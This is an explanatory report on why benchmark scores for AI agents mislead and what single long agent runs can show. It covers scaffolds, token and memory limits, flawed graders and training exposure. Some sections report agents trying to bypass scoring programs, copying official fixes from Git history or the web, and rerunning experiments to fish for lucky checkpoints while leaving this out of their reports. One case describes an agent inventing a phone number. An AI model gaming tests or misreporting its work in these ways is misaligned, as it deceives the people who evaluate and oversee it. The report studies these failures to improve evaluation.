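Opus 4.5's gap shrank from 36 points to less than 8 on the repaired suite, so much of the well-known jump may have depended on faulty tasks. The reasoning settings for the two Claude models also differed between scaffolds on that suite. GPT-5.4's gap of 44 points is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the explanation in the logs is that GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in OpenAI's Codex. Across the tests, answers read from charts were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code. In one CORE-Agent run, broken links left the data folder empty, and GPT-5.4 searched the web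 for the published result and submitted the wrong one. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault and repaired the links.

METR (2026) found no such difference on its own tasks. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant. Claude Code and Codex may have had no advantage because companies build them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

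The most likely way to reconcile these results is that a poorly suited scaffold greatly lowers a model's score, while well-made scaffolds differ little. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* supports this explanation. Changing the scaffold altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, although token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found a gap between scaffolds of 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of short assistant tasks, but no more than 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7's gap falls to 14 points if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures, and the simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two.

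### Instructions and feedback

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of settings that users control. The agents had to find and operate a specialist scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. The experiment varied how much the instructions revealed, whether the model reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the size of the Qwen3.5 model that ran the agent (one of three). The researchers tried all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

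The table covers the three tasks where the specialist model does better than the agent's own model. Each figure is the difference in average score between the best and worst levels of a setting, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs of the same configuration.

| Setting | Finding gene promoters | Estimating galaxy redshift | Predicting RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the instructions | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
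| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to check the answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The information given to the agent mattered most on every task, partly because it varied so widely. It ranged from the task alone to a full recipe for solving it, while the three models came from a single family. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect. The ranking could change again on tasks that take hours.

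Across all four tasks, 42% of configurations finished some of their five runs but not others. With a deadline of minutes, finishing often depends on how quickly the agent happens to find a workable approach. More time raised the average score of finished runs for the largest model but lowered it for the two smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller models spent the extra time on unproductive approaches.

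Feedback during the run can raise scores too. In *AgencyBench*, a second language model plays the user and tells the agent which criteria it has failed. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 28.1% with at most one round of this feedback and 53.1% with at most two, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. A customer who won't be there to point out GPT-5.2's mistakes should expect a pass rate closer to 28.1%, or below it. Readers can judge how much help an agent had only if the tester publishes the full instructions and the rules for feedback.

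### Budgets and machines

A token budget can stop an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens. METR tested this by giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the horizon barely changed. Eight million tokens was evidently enough for those tasks, but a budget that is enough in one scaffold can be too small in another. On SWE-Marathon, a suite of 20 software projects, GPT-5.5 typically used 0.4 million tokens per run in an open scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. A limit of 2 million tokens, for example, would stop most of the Codex runs but few of the Terminus 2 runs.

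In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that running out of time accounted for 31% of the 526 failures they could attribute to agents. Nobody told the agents their time limit, so they couldn't plan around it. But runs that used more tokens weren't more successful. Among runs of the same task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

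The effect of more reasoning is harder to establish. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 36 of 39 tasks at its lowest tested reasoning setting and 38 at its highest. On 19 further tasks from other fields, it solved 16 at the lowest setting and all 19 at the highest. It scored higher with more reasoning both times, but the suites are too small to rule out chance.

The computers that run the agent's programs also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six levels of computing resources for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic's system stopped every run that exceeded those amounts, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut the errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the interrupted runs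 would have failed anyway. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than with the recommended limits.

Most of that gain came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing large software packages, and a small machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need little memory, so a small machine favours them. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to a run and the level of resource use at which the system stops it. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

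Faulty machines can also change which tasks count toward a score, as may have happened on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

### Faulty scoring

Scoring programs reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *CORE-Bench is solved* reports that the grader rejected answers because of tiny rounding differences, and that τ-bench, the customer service suite, counted empty responses as successes. A tester can easily find the second kind of mistake by running an agent that does nothing. Desai and colleagues accepted a task for SWE-Marathon only if such an agent failed it and a human-written solution passed.

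Many faults in a benchmark show up only when agents get good enough to reach them. When the best agents solved about 20% of CORE-Bench, few got far enough for a strict grader to matter. Nadgir and colleagues eventually found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks and usable shortcuts in 20. The errors could lower agents' scores and the shortcuts could raise them, so the 95% score that "solved" the benchmark was unreliable.

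OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, even though OpenAI had built this version of the suite to remove such faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

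About 82 of the 500 problems in the full suite, or 16%, are flawed. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in flawed problems, which a competent engineer might fail.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a suite of harder repairs, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 27.4% of the suite's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of the top score came from broken ones. Engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix would pass.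 On other broken tasks, the agent may have guessed the hidden requirement or found the answer.

A project's maintainers may reject code that passes even a complete set of tests because it is hard to read or maintain. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and defined what they would accept, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro and says the most capable models struggle with the stricter standard. These results don't measure how often maintainers would reject code that passes ordinary tests. A tester could find out by asking maintainers to review a random sample of passing solutions without saying which came from an agent.

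### Reward hacking

An agent can also get a task marked as solved by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. SWE-Marathon tested for this on tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, running 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the scoring program. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the scoring, but none of those 132 submissions earned credit.

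The 13.8% is therefore a rate of attempted cheating, and none of the cheating that Desai and colleagues identified raised a published score. With weaker defences, the cheating could have changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs honestly, so a scoring program that missed the bypasses could have nearly doubled a leading score. The defences included hidden tests, limits on internet access, and a separate agent that checked each task for ways to cheat before the suite was released. Desai and colleagues regard their rates as minimums because some cheating leaves no trace in the logs.

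### Answers within reach

Cheating raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. In each task, an agent must make a change to an open-source project that the project's developers later made themselves. The project's Git history, which records its versions, can contain those later changes, so an agent that searches it may find the official solution and copy it.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language-model judges to read 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. For each company, they looked at the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all of its compared models had passed, and counted a task as hacked if any passing run on it cheated. The share of hacked tasks rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6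 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they report rates from about 1% to 13%. The test set-ups differed, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat as well as a weaker tendency to do so.

Ordinary scores can hide a reduction in cheating. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed, so a leaderboard would show the newer model doing worse on them. But Fable 5 cheated on 36 of its 49 passes, while Fable 5.1 cheated on 4 of its 36. Passes without a confirmed violation therefore rose from 13 to 32.

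Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, measured how much such access adds to a score. It found that 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting on SWE-Bench Pro had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score dropped by only 14 points. If the restrictions affected no other tasks, it could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without doing so. The share of passes that involved cheating therefore overstates how much cheating inflates a score. The restrictions also increased Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12 points to 19, and Cursor published this although it made its own model look worse.

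### Exposure during training

A model can also score higher because it learned the answers in training, which removing internet access doesn't prevent. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce official fixes or exact wording for some problems. In one case Gemini recalled the problem and its solution from the task's identifier alone.

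OpenAI also has evidence that a model used recalled information during a test, which recalling a solution in an interview doesn't prove. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the problem description left it out. Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the suite, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, so 6.2% is an upper estimate of how much recall on this group of problems added to its score.

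Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect, because the model has never seen the answers. The best check is a new suite of the same kind. Nadgir and colleagues tried this with 19 tasks drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics, subjects largely missing from CORE-Bench. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 89.5%, compared with 94.9% on the repaired CORE-Bench. They found no sign that agents had adapted narrowly to the old fields, though a moderate drop could easily go undetected with only 19 tasks. A suite like this also can't show whether the skill extends beyond reproducing papers.

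### Which agents gain, and on which tasks

For each source of error, the table shows which agents benefit, whether the problem is likely to grow with task length, and what would expose it.

| Source | Agents that benefit | Longer tasks | Disclosure or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Those whose model suits it | Probably worse, because the scaffold must manage a longer history | Scaffold version and prompts; a second scaffold |
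| Instructions and feedback | Most agents, by different amounts | Probably worse, because there is more to leave unsaid | Full instructions and every message to the agent |
| Token and time limits | Fast agents that use few tokens | Worse | Share of runs that hit a limit; reruns with a higher one |
| Machines | Those that fit the available memory | Worse, because crashes accumulate | Resource limits and number of crashes |
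| Faulty scoring | Those that know or guess the expected answer | Probably worse, because more checks can be wrong | Human review of failures and passes |
| Reward hacking | Those most inclined to cheat | Probably worse, because there is more time to look for shortcuts | Hidden tests and complete logs |
| Exposure | Those that trained on or can find the answers | Unclear | New private tasks; restricted internet access |

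The effect of task length is mostly an inference. If a machine has a 0.5% chance of crashing each hour (an illustrative rate), crashes will interrupt 6% of 12-hour runs and 30% of 72-hour runs. Scoring errors also accumulate as checks are added. If a task has 32 checks and each wrongly rejects good work 1% of the time, 28% of perfect submissions will fail.

It is less clear whether reward hacking is more common on longer tasks. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people eight hours, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, most of whose tasks are shorter. Much of that difference may arise because the model can see RE-Bench's scoring function. Prior exposure to solutions could inflate scores more on either short or long tasks. A model can memorise a four-line repair more easily than a whole program, but many long tasks involve copying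 well-known software whose code is public.

### The same scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard began with one standard scaffold per benchmark so that differences in scores would come from the models. This works only if the scaffold suits all the models about equally well. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 percentage points. When each model runs in its own maker's scaffold, GPT-5.4 leads by one task, so the large gap mainly reflects how badly CORE-Agent suits GPT-5.4. After the Opus 4.5 result, the leaderboard's team said it was considering scaffolds chosen for particular models.

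Giving each model its best scaffold also has problems. A developer can train a model to work well in its own product, which outside scaffold builders cannot do. Epoch AI points out that testing the leading products also makes results harder to reproduce. The choice of "best" scaffold also depends on how hard the tester looks for it. Starace notes that METR's original time-horizon study spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less effort on the others. Testers should give every model the same tuning effort, because a model tried in more scaffolds also gets more chances at a lucky score.

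Which comparison to run depends on the claim. A customer deciding between Claude Code and Codex should compare the products as sold, because the scaffold is part of the product. A company claiming that its new model is better than the last should run both in the same scaffold, and preferably in more than one, since a single scaffold may happen to suit the newer model. Desai and colleagues tested six combinations in the makers' own software and seven models in a shared scaffold, Terminus 2. A lead that holds in both kinds of test is much better evidence about the model than a lead in either alone.

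## What can one or a few very long runs show?

Some of the most widely discussed results about agents each come from a single project. A task that takes weeks and costs $20,000 is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers usually run it once and study closely what the agent did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such studies open-world evaluations. The tasks are long and messy, and usually set in the real world. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, and researchers draw their conclusions mainly from the agent's logs. One run can show that an agent can do something, but it is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

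### Success rates from a handful of runs

The standard margin of error doesn't work for tiny samples. If an agent succeeds in its only run, its observed rate s is 100% and s(1 − s) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero. Statisticians instead use an exact interval, which contains every success rate that could plausibly have produced the result. For example, an agent with success rate p passes three runs out of three with probability p³. That probability is about 2.5% when p is 29%, and smaller when p is lower. A 95% interval excludes rates that give less than a 2.5% chance of doing so well, so it starts at 29%.

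| Successes on one task | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |

(These limits allow a 2.5% risk of error at each end. The earlier calculation for a 99% claim allowed 5% at the lower end only, and on that standard three successes in three runs would give at least 37%.)

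One success can establish that an agent can do a task, provided that the agent did the work itself and the result is sound. A claim that it usually succeeds, meaning more than half the time, would need six successes in a row, because five would leave the lower limit on its success rate at 48%. A claim that one agent beats another at the task needs at least four runs by each, even if one always succeeds and the other always fails. If two equally good agents had three runs each and three successes between them, one agent would have all three successes 10% of the time. With four runs each and four successes, the figure is 3%. At $20,000 a run, those eight runs would cost $160,000.

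Everything above applies to one fixed task. Even if we knew the exact success rate on that task, our estimate for similar tasks would have a margin of error of about ±80 percentage points, using the between-task variance from the GPT-5 example.

### A compiler, a browser and an app

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment made public in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code (here in C) into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines long, can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, so they could not download an existing compiler, although the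 model had probably seen the code of several in training.

The agents wrote all of the compiler's code, but they had a great deal of human help. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the agents' working environment. When the agents began to compile Linux, all sixteen hit the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could find and fix a different bug.

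This help let the agents divide a long task, which they couldn't split up before, into many shorter ones. Even if all sixteen agents had worked around the clock for two weeks, the average session would have lasted only about 2.7 hours. The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can build a large program when someone gives them excellent tests and a working example to compare against. It is much weaker evidence that one agent can manage two weeks of work in which each step depends on earlier ones.

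Carlini acknowledges that the compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and that the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Some users couldn't compile even a minimal program with the compiler as supplied. However, Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

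Carlini had also given the same task to earlier models, a comparison most single demonstrations lack. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. These results make real progress between versions likely, but Carlini doesn't report how many attempts each model had or whether they all had the same tests.

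Cursor's browser project, from January 2026, was larger, but its result was less clear. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a single project at once, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. At the average price of runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, each trillion tokens would cost about $1.1 million, though discounts for text the models had already read could make the true cost far lower.

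Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system eventually ran continuously for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to the browser's code. According to The Decoder, the browser took several weeks to build. Both accounts can be true if less stable runs came before that week, which would make it the best of an unknown number of attempts. Cursor's engineers also had to design the system that divided the work among the agents.

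The browser could display simple websites, but Lin writes that Cursor never intended it for outside use. Fortune (2026) quotes Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". The amount of code is not much of an achievement in itself. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a skilled engineer who, working with one agent, took three days to build a solid basic program for displaying web pages. It had 20,000 lines, a fiftieth of the browser's total. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the engineer steered the agent and the program did less, but it suggests that using thousands of unsupervised agents is an inefficient way to build a basic browser.

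Cursor also concluded from its experiments that GPT-5.2 was much better than Claude Opus 4.5 at staying focused on long work. According to The Decoder, Cursor concluded that the agents' prompts mattered more than the model or the scaffold. If so, GPT-5.2's advantage could have come from prompts that happened to suit it. Ranking the models would take repeated runs of both, with equal effort spent on the prompts for each.

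Kapoor and colleagues ran a smaller evaluation of their own, the first in a series called CRUX. An agent running Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open scaffold, had to publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because they were more interested in whether the agent could deal with Apple's forms and review process. In 45 minutes, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

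The evaluation cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The useful work took about 0.3% of the ten days, so the length of the run is an especially poor guide to the difficulty of the task.

Kapoor and colleagues list five interventions during the run. Four resulted from faults in the set-up or Apple's rules, such as a scaffold crash and a login that required a person. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details it couldn't find. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and nobody caught the error at the time. Before the run, the team had spent eight hours preparing the agent's computer and accounts, and had made two dry runs that stopped short of contacting Apple.

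Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection. The agent's success rate on this task could be anything from 2.5% to 100%. Even that wide range is enough for some decisions. Four weeks before they published, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps. At a 2.5% success rate, a spammer would still spend only $1,000 on building and submitting apps for each one Apple accepted, not counting the cost of waiting for reviews. Someone who needs a particular app published by a particular date would want to know the typical success rate, and would need many more runs to estimate it.

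### Research questions judged in depth

Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do original AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate.

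An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented machines. This surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The research was poor. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of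 the criticisms that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two failures in two runs are almost no evidence about the success rate, since they are compatible with a rate as high as 84%. The grades and logs add a lot, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the agents failed in similar ways. There were five runs, including two pilots without written reasoning and a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The rerun spent its full $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving money unspent, but it also relied on weak experiments and produced nothing new. If five out of five independent runs have the same weakness, it probably affects at least 48% of such runs. These five runs shared two questions and four used the same model, so they were not independent and the true lower limit is less certain.

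The agents' papers failed even though Kirgis and colleagues repaired a fault in the scaffold, gave the agents an extra day and asked for a more readable draft. That help would have made a success less convincing, but it makes the failure more convincing. However, the grading could have been biased against the agents. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and released the reviews, though at publication they withheld the detailed logs for the question whose original paper was still private.

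Epoch AI's study had a numerical target. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen this method or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU hours.

Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In its logs, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left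 them out of its own. Anyone who read only the two reports would have believed that both methods worked.

Newer models had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding that method, without naming it in its report, but still didn't match the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out a research idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. The follow-up was valuable because it tested an obvious explanation for the first result, that the models failed only because they lacked the right idea.

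Sol's small gain on one task doesn't show that it is a better researcher than Fable 5, because another attempt by each model might reverse the order. Comparing agents with people is also hard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish. Many capable research teams would fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of computing, and their failures rarely become papers. Measuring how far agents are behind researchers in general would require giving several teams the same problem and the same limits, which neither study did. Both studies also used models that newer ones have replaced, so their results may already understate what agents can do.

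### Seven weeks without a comparison

In autumn 2026, a group based mainly in Tübingen gave an AI agent called Horizon a new account on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Horizon ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and its goal was to get people to use what it made. The *Horizon Labs Report*, by Wuhrmann, Schmotz and colleagues, describes the first seven weeks. Horizon published 38 small models for narrow jobs such as restoring missing punctuation, and other users downloaded them about 54,000 times. Running Horizon cost roughly $1,030 in model use at public prices.

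The group checked the most obvious ways this result could be false. It found only 42 downloads by Horizon itself. It also found 143 software projects that use the models, and two research papers by outsiders that test one of them. The models were often the best of their size on new tests that the group created after their release. These findings make it very likely that an agent can publish small models that people find useful.

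People answered 13 requests from Horizon and sent it 7 messages, mostly in the first three days. The group also left copies of Horizon's models public by mistake, and Horizon found them and came to believe that a research lab was running it.

It is much harder to judge whether 54,000 downloads is a good result, because nobody ran a second account alongside Horizon's with a different agent or a human engineer in charge. Five types of model account for about 70% of the downloads, so success may have depended on a few lucky choices of subject. Wuhrmann and colleagues were surprised that downloads kept rising while the agent worked less and less, but downloads of any useful model might keep rising once other software depends on it. Horizon worked an average of only 16 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the seven weeks, so a sensible comparison would be a person with 13 hours and the same computing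 budget.

### Why run such studies at all?

Kapoor and colleagues think that ordinary benchmarks can score agents too high or too low. Training on similar tasks can inflate scores, but an agent can also fail a task for a trivial reason, such as a website's test to block automated programs. In a single long study, a person can deal with such obstacles and see how far the agent gets without them.

They also argue that averages are the wrong measure for early warnings. If an agent can do something once, at high cost and with some help, later agents may soon do it cheaply and often, and regulators and companies need time to prepare. The compiler fits this argument, since one version of Claude succeeded where the previous one had failed. But Apple can't tell from a first success whether it has one month or two years before spam arrives.

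The best reason to run these studies may be the behaviour they uncover. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the store would have given the agent full marks and missed the invented phone number. Epoch AI's researchers found the repeated training runs because they examined the models' work in detail. One such discovery justifies adding a check to future tests, even if nobody knows how common the behaviour is.

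### Objections and safeguards

People may publish only the runs that went well, so readers who see a single success need to know how many attempts were made. The same is true of the companies' day-long runs. Some open-world evaluations do report failures. Kapoor and colleagues list one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing a Pokémon game, stayed stuck in the same place for nearly 80 hours. The remedy is to announce the task and the standard for success in advance, so that readers can notice a missing result, and then report every attempt, including dry runs.

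The paper's six recommendations cover the aim of the study, interventions, logs, live monitoring, dry runs and costs. They don't include a count of every attempt, although Kapoor and colleagues suggest giving a success rate per dollar or a pass@k where feasible. The count should be required, because publishing it takes almost no effort and without it nobody can calculate even the very wide confidence intervals that tiny samples give.

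The lack of replication is harder to fix. Released logs let outsiders check what happened in one run, but only more runs can show what would happen in the next. If the first run fails and researchers can do only one more, it is often better to try a different agent on the same task, as Kirgis and colleagues did, because this tests whether the failure came from a particular model or scaffold. If the first run succeeds, repeating it with the same agent is more useful to a customer who wants to rely on that agent. An exact repeat may be impossible in the real world, though, because Apple can change its rules and more worked examples appear online every month.

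One task can support a real comparison if people can repeat it many times. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR assigned them at random to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better engineers all had the better model. But the result covers only one task, and the advantage could be much larger or smaller on another.

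Researchers in these studies can also choose what counts as success and which parts of the logs matter. Much of the argument about the compiler and the browser arose because their makers had not made clear what they were measuring. Both projects were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but much less so as software for other people to use. A goal fixed in advance would have settled which standard applied. Researchers also need to record every intervention, because otherwise readers may credit the agent with work that people did.

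Outside judges reduce the risk that researchers see what they expected, but they judge only what they are asked to judge. Apple's reviewers, for example, approved an app with a false phone number and a sound switch that didn't work. Released logs let people with other expectations look for what the first readers missed, but they can't remove all disagreement. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full, and even Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or were just too attached to their first ideas.

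A few long runs can also be the start of a larger test. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI asked agents to do three pieces of his own work, and they failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI expanded this into a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, graded by the standards it applies to people. The two leading models earned 65% of the available credit on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, none of which met the standard for an employee. Because agents also fell short on this broader set, the first three failures are less likely to have come from an unlucky choice of tasks.
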